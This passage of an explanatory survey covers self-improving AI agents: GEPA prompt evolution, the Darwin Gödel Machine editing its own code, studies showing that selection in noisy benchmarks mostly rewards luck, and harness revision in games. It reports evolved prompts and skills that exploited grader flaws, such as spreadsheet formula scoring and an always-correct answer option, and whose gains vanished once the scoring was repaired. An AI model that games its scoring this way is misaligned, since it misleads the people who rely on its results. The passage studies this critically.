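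A program that builds a cap set gets the same score every time it runs, but an agent's score varies, so a new version can survive because it is better or because it scored well by chance.

### Evolving a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, applies the loop to prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the available tasks into one set that provides feedback and another for choosing between prompts. Each round has four steps:

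1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs the agent on a small batch of feedback tasks.
2. A model reads the transcripts, the scores and any text from the grader, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt.
3. The agent attempts the same batch with the new prompt. If its score doesn't rise, GEPA discards the prompt.
4. If the score does rise, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on all the tasks in the second set.

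When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the second set.

In step 1, GEPA often chooses a parent other than the prompt with the best average score. It finds the best prompts for each task, drops any prompt if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, and favors those that lead on the most tasks. Suppose one prompt solves the first eight of ten tasks and another solves only the last two. The second has a much lower average but still becomes the parent 20% of the time. This protects unusual approaches, much as islands do in program search.

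One of the test systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. Its original prompt for the second search was a one-sentence request for a query. The evolved prompt includes instructions to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

The table shows average scores on new questions from six benchmarks. MIPROv2 is an earlier method that chooses both instructions and worked examples.

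| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO still did better on competition mathematics, with 38% against 32%.

The rule for choosing which prompt to revise seemed to matter. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA averaged 61.3, compared with 54.9 for a version that always revised the best prompt so far. But Agrawal and colleagues don't state how many times they repeated the optimization, and a second run of either version might have produced a different average.

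### An agent that edits its own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for an AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent in an archive. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The line that led to the best agent included two drops in score, so a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned it.

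After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks probably inflated the 38.0% score. The SWE-bench gain is much too large to be luck alone, because the standard deviation of a score on 200 tasks is at most about 3.5 points.

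The improvements also carried over to another benchmark and another model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model.

Some of the changes improved the agent's tools. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, but its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages. Another change made the agent write several solutions and had a model choose the best, so part of the gain may come from making several attempts at each task. The starting agent was also deliberately basic, which left many standard features to discover.

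The system offers some evidence of cumulative learning. In one comparison, the original agent wrote every revision, while its descendants only attempted the tasks. Scores rose early and then leveled off below those of the full system. This suggests that earlier revisions made the full system's later agents better at revising code. A second variant, which dropped the archive and always revised the latest working agent, also did worse than the full system. Each full run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so checking how much such results vary is slow.

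The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed. Later systems change more of the process. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of all of an agent's descendants. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

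### Choosing between versions with noisy scores

The largest test of these loops is *The Resolution Hypothesis*, published in November 2026. Zeng and colleagues studied seven methods. Four revise text (GEPA, ReasoningBank, and the skill-writing methods SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill), and three revise the harness (HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE). The study tested them with six models on four benchmarks, though not in every combination, for a total of 1,030 independent runs and over 2.1 million test attempts.

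The hypothesis is that models can write better versions of an agent, but the scores are too noisy to show which versions are better. A test's "resolution" is the smallest real improvement it can reliably distinguish from luck.

The 100 real skills had a 3.3-point advantage over equally good imaginary ones, which showed that better versions existed. One of the real skills also scored 57.5% across all ten test tasks, compared with an average of 49.2%. That lead is weaker evidence because, with 160 attempts per skill, the luckiest of 100 equal skills could score up to about 10 points above average.

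The selectors were no better than chance at picking the better of two skills. Zeng and colleagues gave each selector the result of one attempt with each skill and checked its choices against other attempts. The choices were right 49.7% of the time. The selection rules of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, which used two attempts, were right 48.6% of the time, and language models given the full transcripts were right 45% to 49% of the time.

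These figures come from comparing skills on one task at a time, which makes it very hard to tell which skill is better. If one skill succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, a single attempt with each identifies the better one only 55% of the time, with ties broken at random. Most loops combine scores from many tasks. With one attempt per skill at each of 18 tasks, and the same success rates on every task, a loop would choose the better skill about 73% of the time. For a more typical difference of 3 points, it would do so only 57% of the time.

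A more realistic check retested 16 complete runs, half with GEPA and half with SkillOpt-Lite. The recorded gains of up to 9 points almost entirely disappeared, because the loop had been keeping revisions that scored well by chance.

The breeder's calculation for milk yield explains why. Suppose ten versions of an agent differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck adds a standard deviation of 4 points to each score. True differences then account for 1/17 of the variance in scores. The highest score will be about 6.3 points above the average, but the version that earned it will be only about 0.4 points above average in true ability. The rest of its lead is luck, which versions derived from it won't inherit, just as calves don't inherit a cow's luck.

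This process closely resembles genetic drift, because versions replace one another mostly for reasons unrelated to merit. Populations that drift separately also grow apart, as these agents did. All runs of a method began with the same agent, but by the last round the standard deviation of their true abilities was about 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model. A researcher who ran each of the four text-revising methods once on the terminal tasks would identify the best method only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

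If noise is the obstacle, better measurement should help. In the example with ten versions, averaging 16 tests of each would reduce the luck to 1 point, and the winner would be about 1.1 points better than average instead of 0.4. Zeng and colleagues tried this with SkillOpt-Lite. Using 16 validation attempts per task instead of one raised the average final score from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, a mediocre version would sometimes get a very high score by luck, and later versions could not beat that score. However, the more careful selection used 16 times as much computing, and the comparison doesn't show what else that computing could have achieved.

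### Scoring shortcuts that pass for improvement

Some published gains are too large to be luck. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest ones on 12 benchmarks, using three models. They searched the revised prompts and skills for the instruction most likely to explain each gain, then added only that instruction to the original agent. In the 27 cases with a reported gain above 3 points, the added instruction, usually a single sentence, recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

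Many of the rules worked because of flaws in the scoring. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader did not recalculate formulas, so it treated every cell with a formula as empty. An agent passed if it wrote the computed number instead. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the grader accepted only a bare integer. On LiveMathematicianBench, 85 multiple-choice questions had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. This option was the right answer every time.

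The researchers then repaired the scoring and tested the same agents again. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Revised agent | Original agent plus one rule | Original agent, repaired scoring | Revised agent, repaired scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.5% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
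| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.0% | 73.8% | 46.7% | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| HotpotQA | 51.2% | 57.9% | 63.8% | 83.8% | 89.2% |

Across all the repaired benchmarks and models, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The original agents had been much better than their scores suggested.

Selection worked in these cases, but it favored agents that suited the grader. A rule that helps on most tasks produces a gain large enough to stand out from the noise. Learning the required answer format can still be useful if users need the same format. But if one sentence recovers nearly all of a gain, the gain is poor evidence that many improvements built on one another.

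The one-rule test did not always succeed. On LiveMathematicianBench, models often ignored the short rule. The evolved skill stated the same shortcut more persuasively by explaining it, making it the default and repeating it just before the answer.

Some gains remained after the repair. On HotpotQA, the benchmark with two Wikipedia searches, GEPA's prompt still added 5.5 to 7.6 points because it helped the agents find more of the relevant articles. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, two of the harness methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models, and Zeng and colleagues found no scoring flaw there. The original agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and one run achieved a real improvement of 29 points by changing only this setting.

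Zeng and colleagues did not examine the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also succeeded on a second benchmark, so a flaw in one grader is unlikely to explain its whole gain. But its starting agent was basic and may have had similarly simple faults to repair.

### What later rounds add

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 runs of up to ten rounds, covering 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In each round, a model proposed up to four edits to a skill, and the system kept the new version unless its validation score fell. Only 55 of 388 new versions beat every earlier version in their run.

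Records became rarer over time, falling from 38 of 167 versions (23%) in the first four rounds to 17 of 221 (8%) in later rounds. But six of the 11 revised skills that the researchers selected came from rounds 6 to 9, so stopping after round 5 would have missed most of them. Nine of the 11 did better than the original skill on new test questions.

A record validation score in a late round can also be luck. With GPT-5.5 on LiveMathematicianBench, the selected skill raised the validation score from 51.4% to 57.1%, a difference of two questions, but accuracy on the test questions fell from 49.1% to 42.5%.

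Liu and colleagues also tested whether failures help. In each combination, one run showed the model only failed attempts, another only successful ones, and a third both. Of the 11 selected skills, nine came from runs with both kinds of attempt, two from runs with only failures, and none from runs with only successes.

On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5's score rose from 50.2% to 85.8% when the model revising its skill was given only failed attempts, but fell to 47.7% when that model was given only successful ones. Repeated sampling could not explain the gain, since the original agent solved only 54.8% of the tasks even when one success among its attempts was enough. The key lesson from the failures was that formulas left the required cells empty, the same scoring flaw that Zeng and colleagues found. The agent had learned a requirement of the grader that successful attempts had not revealed. This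 makes the result weaker evidence of learning from failure than it first appears.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a RELAI experiment with two phases of revision, in which each method was allowed 200 attempts per phase. Only the company's own method passed both tests. The experiment shows how different methods can go wrong when new tasks arrive.

| Method | 12 original tasks, after phase 1 | All 22 tasks, after phase 1 | All 22 tasks, after phase 2 |
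|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI's method | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, with separate lessons for particular tasks. The researchers think GEPA had memorized details that did not help on new tasks. Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as better handling of badly formed commands, but then got worse in the second phase. RELAI's method rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already solve, which may have favored more general changes.

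The samples are too small to establish these explanations. With 22 tasks and two attempts at each, GEPA's apparent failure to transfer is a difference of one success, 24 instead of 25. Meta-Harness's decline is a difference of four successes. The rule against breaking old tasks also depends on reliable test results, since a chance failure can make it look as if a revision broke a task.

### Revision compared with more attempts

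In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues asked whether the computing used for revision would achieve more if it were used for repeated attempts instead. They found no average gain from revision on 34 new terminal tasks. They also compared several methods on all 89 tasks, allowing five attempts per task. The table gives averages for three models. In the first column, the agent had no access to the tests and had to submit one answer. In the second, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

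| Use of the budget | One answer, no tests | Any success, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both columns, revising a shared harness did worse than making independent attempts. The best revised harness, chosen using the tests, solved 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, only about 2 percentage points more than the original. Most of the apparent benefit of revision came from having more chances to succeed.

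The same study also contains some of the strongest positive results of 2026. Its agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how efficiently it completes them compared with a human. The agents had 2,000 actions and could change their own harness while playing.

| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
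|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and other harness code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Agents wrote tools to compare successive images and track routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed harness and 100 when it could revise everything. On five longer strategy and simulation games, where each agent had 12 hours, revision raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

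Games may suit revision better than terminal tasks because their rules are unfamiliar and they give detailed feedback throughout, while a terminal task may give only a pass or fail at the end. A minimal harness is also enough for most terminal tasks these models can solve.

These results are good evidence that agents can improve by building tools from experience, but not that they evolve by selection. Each agent revised a single harness as it played, with no population of versions and no rule that copied the best. The agents improved through informed edits, as with written lessons. The results also don't show that an agent would do better at a new game, because each harness was specific to one game and the researchers reported the best score in each run.

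### Exact scores, stronger models and changes to the weights

Program search can avoid much of this drift. A program that builds a cap set of 451 points always scores higher than one that builds a set of 450, so the system can keep even tiny improvements and build on them. When a score does vary, as with a program's running time, repeating the test often takes little compute. Zeng and colleagues point to steady gains in code for graphics processors and programs that play Atari games, but they did not test whether low noise explains these gains.

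Exact scoring doesn't prevent shortcuts, because a flaw in the grader rewards the same trick every time. Some program search is also noisy, as retraining LIMEN's robot designs showed.

Stronger models might write improvements large enough to detect, or judge their own revisions better. Zeng and colleagues tested models including Kimi K3, one of the strongest available at the time, but their detailed experiments on choosing between skills used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash and terminal tasks. Better models did not clearly make testing more reliable. Noise fell mainly where agents already had close to a perfect score and little room to improve.

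All of these studies kept the weights frozen. Reinforcement learning also works with noisy results, but it doesn't have to accept or reject a whole version based on one comparison. Each update combines many attempts and changes the weights only slightly, so a lucky success has less influence and later updates can correct it. None of the experiments tested whether small improvements would accumulate if an agent alternated between revising the harness and updating the weights.
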